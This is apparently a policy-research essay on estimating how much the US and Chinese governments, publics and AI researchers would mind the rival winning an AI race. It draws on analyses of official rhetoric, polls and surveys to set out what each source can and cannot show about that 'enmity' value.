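This matters for the race model because Armstrong and colleagues treated enmity as fixed during the race. If Beijing's hostility is largely a response to American language, a change in that language might reduce it. But Chinese officials may be matching Washington's tone without changing their view of an American victory, and a text score would be the same in either case.

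### Speakers and their audiences

Public statements reflect what an audience wants to hear as well as what the speaker believes. Marandici (2023), in *A Second Cold War?*, counted hostile references to China in American presidential debates from 1960 to 2020 and found the most in 2020, when candidates were seeking votes during the pandemic. Companies can also influence what politicians say. Leung (2025), in *Firm Lobbying, Trade Rhetoric, and the Unraveling of the U.S.-China Free Trade*, argues that some firms lobby against free trade and help legislators present the issue to voters as one of harmful foreign behaviour. A legislator's speech may therefore reflect a lobbying campaign more than how much the legislator would mind a Chinese success.

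Official Chinese text is more obviously filtered, because the Communist Party controls it, but for some purposes this is an advantage. Lingua Sinica, a publication about Chinese-language media, points out that the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, uses formal, repetitive language and exists to send political signals, so it suits frequency counts. In 2025, Xi Jinping appeared in close to 600 of its headlines, more than three times as many as the premier, Li Qiang. A change in such a paper's language is usually deliberate, and it is good evidence of what the leadership wants readers to think but poor evidence of what engineers and executives at DeepSeek or Alibaba think.

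Hope (2026), in *Party Messaging Belies International Outreach*, found that the *People's Daily* portrays the United States as a dangerous power in decline, a portrayal that often conflicts with what the Chinese Communist Party tells foreigners. A corpus of diplomatic speeches could therefore make Beijing look friendlier than a corpus of domestic newspapers from the same week. Comparing the two would at least show how much the hostility score depends on the audience.

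Differences in who speaks can also distort comparisons between countries. *MDAF* (2026) applies automated labels to texts about China policy from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In Australia, national leaders and the government as a whole accounted for 81% of the texts, while in Canada and Britain regional governments such as Quebec's and Scotland's accounted for a larger share. One country might score as more hostile than another only because its prime minister speaks more often.

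### From hostile language to enmity

Researchers can test a text score by checking whether it moves with measures from other sources. The monthly newspaper index in *U.S.-China Tension* (Rogers, Sun and Sun, 2024) rises and falls with discussion of U.S.-China tension in presidents' State of the Union addresses, the share of bills in Congress that are hostile to China, and disagreements between the two countries at the United Nations. Companies also invest less when the index is high. Researchers can also compare text scores with public opinion. *Large-scale Quantitative Evidence of Media Impact on Public Opinion toward China* (2020) combines 101 surveys and reports that the tone of *The New York Times* toward China in one year correlates strongly with Americans' views of China the next year.

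These scores therefore measure something real about the relationship, but e also depends on how bad a disaster would be, which none of them measures. In the earlier example, a government's enmity fell from 0.4 to 0.1 when it came to believe that a disaster would mean extinction. It valued its own success at 100, the rival's at 60 and a disaster at −300. Suppose it had also grown more hostile and valued the rival's success at only 40. Its speeches about the rival would have become angrier, but its enmity would still have fallen from 0.4 to 60/400, or 0.15.

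Even if beliefs about disaster stayed the same, the score would still have to be converted into a value of e. The simplest assumption is a straight line, e = a + b × score. Finding a and b requires values of e at two times from another source. Without those values, a doubling of the score could mean a rise in e from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0.80 to 0.81.

These studies also don't measure hostility over AI in particular. Congress classed at most 56 of Zhang and Wang's 1,504 bills under science, technology and communications, and the most frequent words in the bills include "Taiwan", "Russia" and "security". A dispute over Taiwan may well raise the stakes of losing an AI race, since a government would fear what a hostile state might do with the technology. But the shifts in American and Chinese language in 2018 and 2019 came before ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show how either government's view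 of AI has changed since.

### Counting language about AI itself

The online project *International AI Narratives Research* sorts the metaphors in 300,000 words about AI and finds that four account for almost all of them: a race toward a destination, a journey without a race, a war, and a building project. Industry speakers used the race metaphor very consistently, while academics and campaigners used a wide mixture. A count of race metaphors will therefore rise when more executives testify, even if attitudes toward China stay the same. Counts are also hard to compare between countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the stronger forms of the race narrative come almost entirely from the West. If so, a low count in Chinese texts would be weak evidence of low enmity.

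Researchers now have better materials for counting hostile language in Chinese. Manoj's *New Dashboard* (2026) introduced a tracker that labels Chinese officials' statements about the United States since January 2021 by speaker, tone and topic. These labels would let researchers compare statements on technology with the rest. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) provides 118 million articles from state media in many languages. Researchers could select those that discuss both AI and a foreign rival, but they would first need to change CSET's keyword rule, because twenty characters make only three or four words in English but can make a whole sentence in Chinese.

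Such a count would be more useful if it separated the quantities in the race model. These invented sentences could all appear in a speech about competition with China, but they bear on different things:

| Sentence | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|
| "We are in an AI arms race." | That the speaker sees a race |
| "They are only three months behind." | The margin, Δ |
| "Their companies skip safety tests." | Low trust in the rival's safety, t |
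| "They would cheat on any pause." | Low trust that the rival would keep an agreement |
| "Even if their AI worked perfectly, losing would be a catastrophe." | High enmity, e |

The keyword rule in *Contending Frames* would record only the first sentence, the least informative one. A language model could probably sort the five kinds at low cost, and human coders could check a sample, with agreement corrected for chance. The last kind may be rare, because politicians seldom have reason to imagine a rival's AI working perfectly.

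## How the arms race framing spread in the United States and China

Knowing who uses race language, and why, makes it easier to interpret. In the United States, military contractors, AI companies and officials from both main parties have invoked a race with China, often to support conflicting policies. China's leaders also want their country to lead the world in AI, but they usually describe the technology as a source of economic growth and a subject for international cooperation.

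### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, announced a plan for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing a race began with that plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article draws on *When the Chips are Down* (2026), in which Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim traced how the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China.

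Companies soon took up the idea. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the military contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

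Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, used the arms race framing to argue against regulation. Testifying to the Senate in 2018, he warned that if America restricted technologies such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. The hearing followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. In 2016, Zuckerberg had tried to win over the Chinese government.

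Others used the arms race framing to argue for military spending. In 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, pressed for a larger budget on the same grounds. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. They had a clear reason to talk about China, although that may not be why they won the contracts.

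The National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body, gave the framing official backing. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and many of its members came from industry. In 2021 it warned that the United States was not prepared for China's progress. It recommended increasing the Pentagon's AI spending fivefold and tightening controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

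In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Several of the people behind the controls had overlapped at the White House science office and at CSET, the Georgetown centre whose researchers had counted how often American news framed AI as a competition. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at the commission.

After the release of ChatGPT the next month, some officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. In the race model, this belief raises enmity, e, by raising the stakes, even if nobody's feelings about China change. Dario Amodei of Anthropic took a similar view in a 2024 essay, proposing that allied countries develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts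 that in the same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a government programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

### The 2025 AI Action Plan

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones. David Sacks, Trump's chief AI adviser, argued that R1 showed Trump was right to revoke the order, which he said had held back American companies. Sacks was using the arms race framing, which had earlier been used to justify new trade controls, to justify removing domestic rules.

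The White House declared in the first line of its AI Action Plan, published that July, that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and wider use of American technology abroad. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near, so they defined victory differently. For Sacks, winning meant the world running on American technology instead of China's. Phenomenal World (2025) describes this as a change from guarding America's advantage in chips to exploiting it.

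Democrats used similar language. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of winning against China. By then, people had invoked the race in support of very different policies:

| Policy | Who invoked the race for it |
|---|---|
| Restrict sales of advanced chips to China | The Biden administration, Anthropic |
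| Allow more of those sales | Nvidia, David Sacks |
| Spend more on military AI | Palantir, Scale AI |
| Reject a California bill requiring safety tests | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz |
| Loosen copyright limits on training data | OpenAI |

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Nvidia even cited the race as a reason to sell China the chips that Anthropic wanted to withhold.

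### The language of 2026

American officials' language became still harsher in the summer of 2026. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the "biggest risk" of AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). Two days later, at an event on export controls, Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" of the contest and China the "supervillain", and Senator Jim Banks called it a "moral race" (Quaggin, *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race*, 2026).

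In September Bessent went further at an event held by the conservative news site Breitbart. Gonzalez's *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026) highlighted his remark that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI. ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reported that he also said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won. Taken literally, this describes a rival's victory as a disaster and gives an e of about 1.

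A few days later, Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. The next day Trump rejected the idea, as Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He said America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He also said people were warning of "things that won't happen". The second remark matters as much as the first, because a leader who thinks disaster is very unlikely sees little to gain from slowing down and might refuse even if his enmity were low.

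The same week, Attorney General Todd Blanche used the framing to support law enforcement. According to IANS's *US cannot lose AI race to China* (2026), he promised action against Chinese people and companies that steal from American technology businesses.

By November Bessent's tone was milder. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he told the National Committee on US-China Relations he wanted "a constructive relationship" with China. He described a new dialogue on the shared risks of AI but expected competition to continue. His view of a Chinese victory may have changed in the two months between the speeches, but he was also addressing a different audience, and Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. A researcher who scored only one speech could reach a very different estimate from one who scored only the other.

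### What Chinese officials say

China's main AI strategy, the AI+ initiative, focuses on using AI throughout the economy. Transformer found that it does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to promote growth and cope with demographic change. The country's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, includes a brief commitment to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". In the *People's Daily*, China's top economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

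The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a broadly useful technology more than a machine that matches people. The Trump administration now prefers to call AI "superintelligence", so counting that word in both countries' official texts would exaggerate the difference in their ambitions.

In July 2026, Xi drew on the same history of inventions in the *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, which opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not "a solo performance by a single country". He also announced 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and welcomed the creation of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

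Xi's speech was less neutral than its vocabulary suggests, but a search for terms such as "race" or "rivalry" would not show this. He urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably as a criticism of the United States, which justifies its chip controls on national security grounds. The training places and the new organisation may also increase China's influence.

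Chinese leaders use harder language too, especially at home. The State Council's 2017 plan described AI as a new focus of international competition. In 2021 Xi told a meeting of Chinese scientists that technological innovation had become the main battlefield of international strategic competition. The contrast with his Shanghai speech resembles the gap that Hope found between the *People's Daily* and the Party's messages to foreigners. Xi was speaking about technology in general, but his words are evidence against the idea that only Americans see a contest.

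### Is the race a fiction?

The best-known sceptic of the arms race framing is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction* and co-wrote *When the Chips are Down*. He argues, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He criticises the story that China is racing to build superintelligence and use it to dominate the world, and concludes that people associated with the United States constructed and promoted almost all of it.

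China's actions, as well as its officials' statements, offer some support for this view. Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control, though a state programme to build AGI would probably need such control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

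Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution put Alibaba's planned AI investment at more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026.

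Sceptics also point out that the arms race framing benefits AI companies. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls it a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it brings them government support. The framing has been a convenient argument for companies seeking contracts or lighter regulation.

However, low spending is ambiguous evidence, because Chinese companies might spend more if they could. Chan attributes their shortage of computing power to American export controls and limited capital. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would not make sense for developers with fewer chips and less money. A country that badly wanted to win but could not buy enough chips might therefore choose the same strategy as one that did not care about AGI. Similarly, the laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed* might have shown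 restraint only because it had no real chance of winning.

The profit motive does not explain everyone's belief in the race. Axios reported that senior Biden officials were unusually blunt in private, describing every move as an attempt to keep China from winning. They would have had no reason to say this in private if they were only performing for voters. Trump's remarks in September 2026 are also some evidence against the view that the industry still drives the race framing, since he was contradicting the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. However, years of lobbying may have helped produce sincere belief in both administrations.

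Those who think the race is real can cite China's 2030 target and Xi's remark about a battlefield. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment and a Reuters report that Beijing had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

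The sceptics can reply that this is evidence of ambition and caution, and that a government could want a leading AI industry without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. Aleksei Turbov (2026) of Cambridge's Bennett School observes that Washington judges leadership by computing power and the performance of the best models, while Beijing judges it by how widely the country uses AI. Both governments could therefore believe they were winning.

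The evidence best fits a position between the two sides. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition is real but questions whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a permanent advantage. China's leaders regard technology as a field of rivalry and want their country to lead in AI. The evidence that they are racing to superintelligence is much weaker, although it could change quickly. In October 2025, for example, NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

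Settling this dispute would not give a value of e, because whether speakers believe the story matters more for measuring enmity than whether it is true. An American official who wrongly thinks that China is racing may dread a Chinese victory as much as one who is right.

### When speakers have something to gain

Speakers' motives can bias a measure of enmity in either direction. A company that talks about China to win a contract will seem more hostile than it is, and a government that talks about cooperation to gain standing abroad will seem less hostile than it is.

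These errors are larger when a researcher compares the two countries. Suppose both governments have an enmity (e) of 0.4, and a researcher estimates e from their language. If American speakers overstate their hostility by 0.2 and Chinese speakers understate theirs by 0.2, the estimates will be 0.6 for the United States and 0.2 for China. The United States will then seem three times as hostile as China.

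Changes in the estimates will be accurate if each error stays the same over time, but speakers' incentives change. Zuckerberg had reason to praise China while Facebook hoped to operate there, and reason to warn about it once senators were considering regulation. Researchers could remove some of this error by comparing statements that one person makes to similar audiences. They could also give more weight to private remarks, like those of Biden's officials, and to statements that do not help the speaker's case for money or lighter rules.

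A few statements come closer to the quantity in the race model. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warned that officials in an AI race might similarly accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. By the indifference question, accepting a 10% risk to prevent a rival's safe success implies an enmity of at least 0.1. The warning is notable because Schmidt had chaired the national security commission, and Wang, as head of Scale AI, had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". But the three men were predicting what officials might do, and had not asked any of them what risk they would accept.

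### Whether the framing makes relations worse

Researchers have worried about race language almost since it appeared. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that both the story of a race and an actual race could increase the risk of conflict or encourage developers to neglect safety. An essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) includes the related argument that the framing could be self-fulfilling. If Chinese leaders hear American officials promise to dominate AI, they may expect the United States to cut corners and refuse any agreement. In the race model, that expectation would lower their trust. They might also come to fear an American victory more, which would raise enmity (e).

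*The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* provides the best statistical evidence. It found a link between American statements and later Chinese hostility, but it does not separate words from policies or focus on AI. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* attributes the worsening contest mainly to actions, describing a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and China's responses lead to further escalation.

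Evidence about AI language in particular is mostly anecdotal. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in 2025 when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line about dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. In Washington, conservatives criticised Senator Bernie Sanders in 2026 for discussing international cooperation on AI with two Chinese scientists. In both cases the framing seems to have made cooperation harder to advocate, but neither case shows whether the framing changed any government's decisions.

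Events in autumn 2026 suggest that these effects have limits. In September, Bessent told an audience that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, but by November he was promoting a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety. It is unclear whether the two governments would have agreed on more without the harsh language.

A more direct test would compare Chinese statements about AI from shortly before and after American speeches that announced no new policy, such as Bessent's remarks at the Breitbart event.

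## What the American and Chinese publics say about each other

Officials and executives often have something to gain from how they describe a rival. Anonymous poll respondents usually have less to gain, and pollsters can ask them directly about the other country. Most of the polls from 2025 and 2026 measure how warm, threatened or ambitious people feel, and none gives a value of e.

### American views of China

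Most Americans dislike China, but fewer do than a few years ago. In March 2026, 27% of 3,507 adults had a favourable opinion of it, up from 14% in 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (2026). When Pew asked 8,512 adults in January which label fitted China best, 60% chose "competitor", 28% "enemy" and about 10% "partner".

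The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026) draws on two surveys of about 1,000 adults each, from March and May 2026. Its labels for China differed from Pew's, and 37% of respondents chose "rival", 21% "adversary", 18% "necessary partner" and 2% "ally". Another 21% said they didn't know, while almost everyone in Pew's survey picked a label.

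YouGov polled 1,000 Americans in early May 2026 for the *AI and China Survey* (2026) by American Compass, a conservative think tank that campaigns for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. The survey's figures imply that about 61% of respondents saw China as a rival or adversary. This is close to the Chicago Council's 58%, so the sponsor's position does not seem to have distorted the answers to this question.

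### Wanting to lead in AI

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 43% of whom thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% thought it not too or not at all important.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) gives a very different impression. RAND, a research institute, asked 2,000 Americans in spring 2025 to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. Because 72% gave a rating of 6 or more, RAND concluded that the public agreed with the White House that AI was a contest the country must win. But 6 is just above the midpoint of the scale, and Pew's figure would have been 77% if it had included "somewhat important" answers. The 37% who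 gave a rating of 10 are better evidence of strong feeling.

In American Compass' survey, a quarter of respondents rejected the idea of a race by choosing the answer "AI is not a 'race,' everyone benefits from technological progress", while half (54% in American Compass' own summary) said that winning was very or somewhat important. The first answer comes close to expressing low enmity, because someone who benefits from everyone's progress loses little when a rival succeeds. However, it combines two claims, and a person could believe both that there is a race and that everyone gains from it.

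Many Americans also think their country is behind China in AI. In Pew's June survey, 36% said China was more advanced and 12% said the United States was. In the race model, this is a belief about the margin, Δ, and it could make people more eager to hurry without making them more hostile.

### Chinese views of the United States

*Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports on a telephone survey of 1,002 adults in mainland China. It was conducted between April and June 2025 for the Chicago Council and the Carter Center, a peace organisation in Atlanta. In the survey, 17% called the United States a friend of China and 83% said it was not.

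The Carter Center also runs a survey series with Emory University, described in *Threat and Opportunity* (2026). In July and August 2025, 1,428 people gave the United States an average warmth of 37 out of 100. Between late October and 1 January 2026, 2,506 people gave it 34. The share who saw the United States as a threat to China's national security rose from 61% to 73% between the two rounds. The researchers used the first round as a pilot to refine their questions, so some of this change may come from the new wording.

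Sampling is difficult in China. Interviewers for the telephone survey completed about one interview for every 92 of the 91,806 mobile numbers on their list, and people who will discuss foreign policy with a stranger may not be typical. The Carter Center series uses a Chinese survey company's panel and fills quotas for age, gender and region, so its sample matches the population on those traits but perhaps not on others, such as interest in politics.

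Censorship also affects the answers. The state controls the news, so people may sincerely hold the hostile view of America that they find in the *People's Daily*. But some may hide opinions that differ from the official line, so their poll answers don't reflect what they think.

Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how much people hide their views. They give half the sample a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "The United States is a friend of China". Each person says only how many of the statements they agree with. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives an estimate of the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to admit it.

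Kafura and colleagues note that other organisations' surveys have found similar patterns. Tsinghua University, for example, found in April 2024 that 81% of Chinese people had an unfavourable view of the US government. The similar results make a sampling accident unlikely, but self-censorship could bias all the surveys in the same direction.

### Comparing the two publics

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) provides American figures to set beside the Chinese ones.

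| What pollsters measured | Americans on China | Chinese on the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, from 0 to 100 | 35 | 34 |
| Threat | 50% call China's rise a critical threat | 73% call the US a threat to national security |
| Preferred policy | 53% cooperation, 44% limiting its power | 23% cooperation, 15% limiting its power, 61% a mixture |
| Wish to lead in AI | 43% extremely or very important | No comparable figure |

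The two publics are about equally cool toward each other. Americans seem much keener on cooperation, mostly because the pollsters gave only the Chinese the option of choosing a mixture of policies. Among the Chinese who chose one policy or the other, about 61% preferred cooperation, compared with 55% of Americans.

The two publics also differ about China's aims. In 2026, 78% of Americans told the Chicago Council that China wants to play a dominant role in the world. In the 2025 telephone survey, 41% of Chinese people said their country should be the dominant leader, and 48% preferred shared leadership. An American who expects China to use powerful AI to dominate others has more to lose if China succeeds, and so has a higher e. The Chinese government's aims may differ from those of its citizens.

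### Why none of these numbers is e

Someone can give a low warmth score and still have a low e. They might detest the Chinese government, rate it 5 out of 100, and still think its safe success would be far better than a disaster that could kill everyone.

RAND found that people who were more familiar with AI thought American leadership in it was more important, but were no more worried about China becoming the leader. It inferred that many people want their country to lead because they see opportunities in the technology, and that their concern about China comes from their broader views of that country.

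Questions about threats come closer to measuring enmity, because they concern harm. But the answers are ambiguous. Of the Chinese respondents who saw the United States as a threat, 83% were worried about Taiwan and 80% about trade and economics. Opposition to cooperation is also ambiguous, since it may come from low trust rather than enmity.

None of these questions covers the other half of e, how bad a disaster would be, but Americans do worry about that. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Affordability vs. Accountability* found that half of Americans call AI a critical threat to their country, the same share that said so of China's rise in 2025.

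Such fears lower e, but they don't always make people cautious. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, contrary to what the researchers expected. The paper suggests that some people regard military AI as a strategic necessity.

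### The choice between safety and the lead

No published poll appears to have asked people to choose between a rival's safe success and a riskier win by their own country, the choice that defines e. The closest is an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research, in which a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

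This answer puts an upper limit on a voter's enmity, but the limit depends on what the voter thinks the rules would achieve. Suppose a voter believes that there is a 20% risk of disaster without the rules, whoever wins. The voter also believes that the rules would raise China's chance of finishing first from 30% to 60%. The outcome without rules is worth 0.8(1 − 0.3e) to this voter, and if the rules cut the risk to r, the outcome with them is worth (1 − r)(1 − 0.6e). Setting the two equal gives the highest e at which the voter would still accept the rules:

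| Risk of disaster with the rules | Voter accepts them if e is below |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.33 |
| 15% | 0.19 |
| 18% | 0.08 |

Voters who expect the rules to work well might therefore support them despite considerable enmity toward China, but those who expect little from the rules would support them only if they felt almost no enmity. Others may support the rules because they don't believe the rules would make America lose its lead.

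A better poll would ask respondents to assume that China's AI would certainly be safe and that an American victory would carry some risk of disaster. If the pollster randomly varied that risk between levels such as 1%, 10% and 30%, the share who still preferred an American victory at each level would be the share whose e was above that level. Asking the same question in China, with the countries reversed, would produce the first directly comparable estimates for the two publics. However, many people would struggle with such an unfamiliar choice, and some would refuse to believe that a Chinese AI was safe.

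### Does mentioning China change the answers?

Politicians often warn that safety rules would let China win, but comparing separate polls suggests that this warning has little effect. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a poll that did not mention China, in which 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, and 23% wanted speed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, December 2025) reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters that presented speed as a way "to stay ahead of countries like China". About 80% still preferred a careful approach.

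However, the two questions differed in other ways. The Axios poll's fast option included a warning about mistakes, while Fox News's description of the careful option mentioned risks to the United States. People may also want both safety and the lead when they don't have to choose. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, and 79% thought it important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries.

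The best-known experiment, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, predates ChatGPT. It randomly assigned Americans to read different messages about an AI arms race. A message that the United States must stay ahead of China had little effect. A warning from Elon Musk that the race could lead to a catastrophic war reduced agreement with spending more on military AI by 27%. But everyone, including those who read no message, first read that an arms race with China was beginning, so the results can't show what happens when people hear nothing about China.

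*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people in seven countries, including China, judged regulations whose features varied. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. A similar experiment could include "China takes the lead" as a feature to measure how much safety people would give up to prevent it.

Wording can greatly affect poll answers about cooperation. Fox News (2026) found in May that about six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to regulate AI independently instead of coordinating with other countries. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), conducted the same month, 77% of 750 Republican voters said they would support President Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China. ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, had told respondents that Trump could "force them to agree to American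 rules" and stop terrorists from using AI to build biological weapons. Republicans may well accept a deal that looks like an American victory, but this result is poor evidence that they would accept one requiring concessions from both sides.

### Party and age

Republicans and older Americans are more hostile to China and care more about America leading in AI. In Pew's January survey, 44% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats called China an enemy. (Pew's party figures include people who lean toward each party.) In June, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for America to lead in AI. The figure was 56% for people aged 65 and over and 26% for those under 30.

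Views also differ by age within the parties, especially among Republicans. In that party, 55% of those aged 50 and over called China an enemy, compared with 32% of those under 50. A single national value of e would hide these differences, and the people who make decisions about AI are not a random sample of the country.

Some of the gap between Democrats and Republicans may reflect their views of Trump more than their views of China. Democrats' warmth toward China rose from 29 to 42 between 2024 and 2025, and the Chicago Council suggests that many were reacting against Trump's approach to competing with China.

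### Does public opinion move policy?

American policy has recently gone against public opinion on both chips and the pace of development. In the Chicago Council's 2026 surveys, 69% of respondents supported a ban on selling sensitive technology to China. In an American Compass survey, 58% wanted no AI chips sold there. The Trump administration nevertheless allowed Nvidia to sell China its advanced H200 chips, although Chinese restrictions had held up the sales.

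In late September 2026, 64% of 2,140 adults said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage. But slightly less than half of the public rated competing with China as a highly important aim of AI policy (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten gave that rating to keeping AI under human control.

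The gap may exist partly because voters don't know whom to reward. In the same poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Public opinion may still matter over longer periods. Geyiktepe and Rodrik found that presidents' language about China came to match a wider debate that was already hostile, but Congress, newspapers and think tanks, as well as ordinary people, shaped that debate.

In China, the best evidence shows opinion following policy. The 2025 telephone survey was under way on 12 May, when the two governments announced a deal to lower tariffs. The share of respondents who called the United States a friend rose from 13% before the announcement to 20% after it, and support for a policy of friendly cooperation rose from 18% to 28%. With samples of this size, the first change is only just larger than chance could explain, but the second is less likely to be due to chance.

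Chinese respondents may have warmed to the United States, or they may have felt safer expressing friendly views once their leaders had signed a deal. Neither is evidence that the public was pushing Beijing toward an agreement. If Chinese opinion mostly follows official policy, polls there will add little to what researchers can learn from government statements.

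## What AI researchers and national-security specialists say

In a race model, enmity matters only among people who can trade safety for speed. Most voters can't make that choice, but AI researchers and national-security officials make it or advise those who do. In 2018, for example, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to recognise objects in images, and Google then announced that it would not renew its contract.

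Few surveys ask AI researchers or national-security specialists about rivals in AI. In those that come closest, AI researchers from several countries rated the risks of US-China competition over AI as less important than the American public did, while American policymakers felt more threatened by China than the public did.

### Whom AI researchers trust

The most detailed evidence on researchers is seven years old. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, reports a survey of people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey in September and October 2019. Respondents rated from 0 to 3 how much they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest if those organisations were in a position to do so. An earlier survey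 of 2,000 American adults included similar questions.

| Question (scale from 0 to 3) | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the US military | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| Trust in the United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| Importance of reducing risks from US-China competition over AI | 1.77 | 2.52 |

The researchers' rating of the US military comes only from those working in the United States. As a group, the researchers trusted Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent less than every American technology company on the list except Facebook. These scores mix trust with enmity. A respondent might give Baidu a low score because they think it is careless (low trust, t) or because they think it is likely to put a perfectly safe AI to bad use (high enmity, e).

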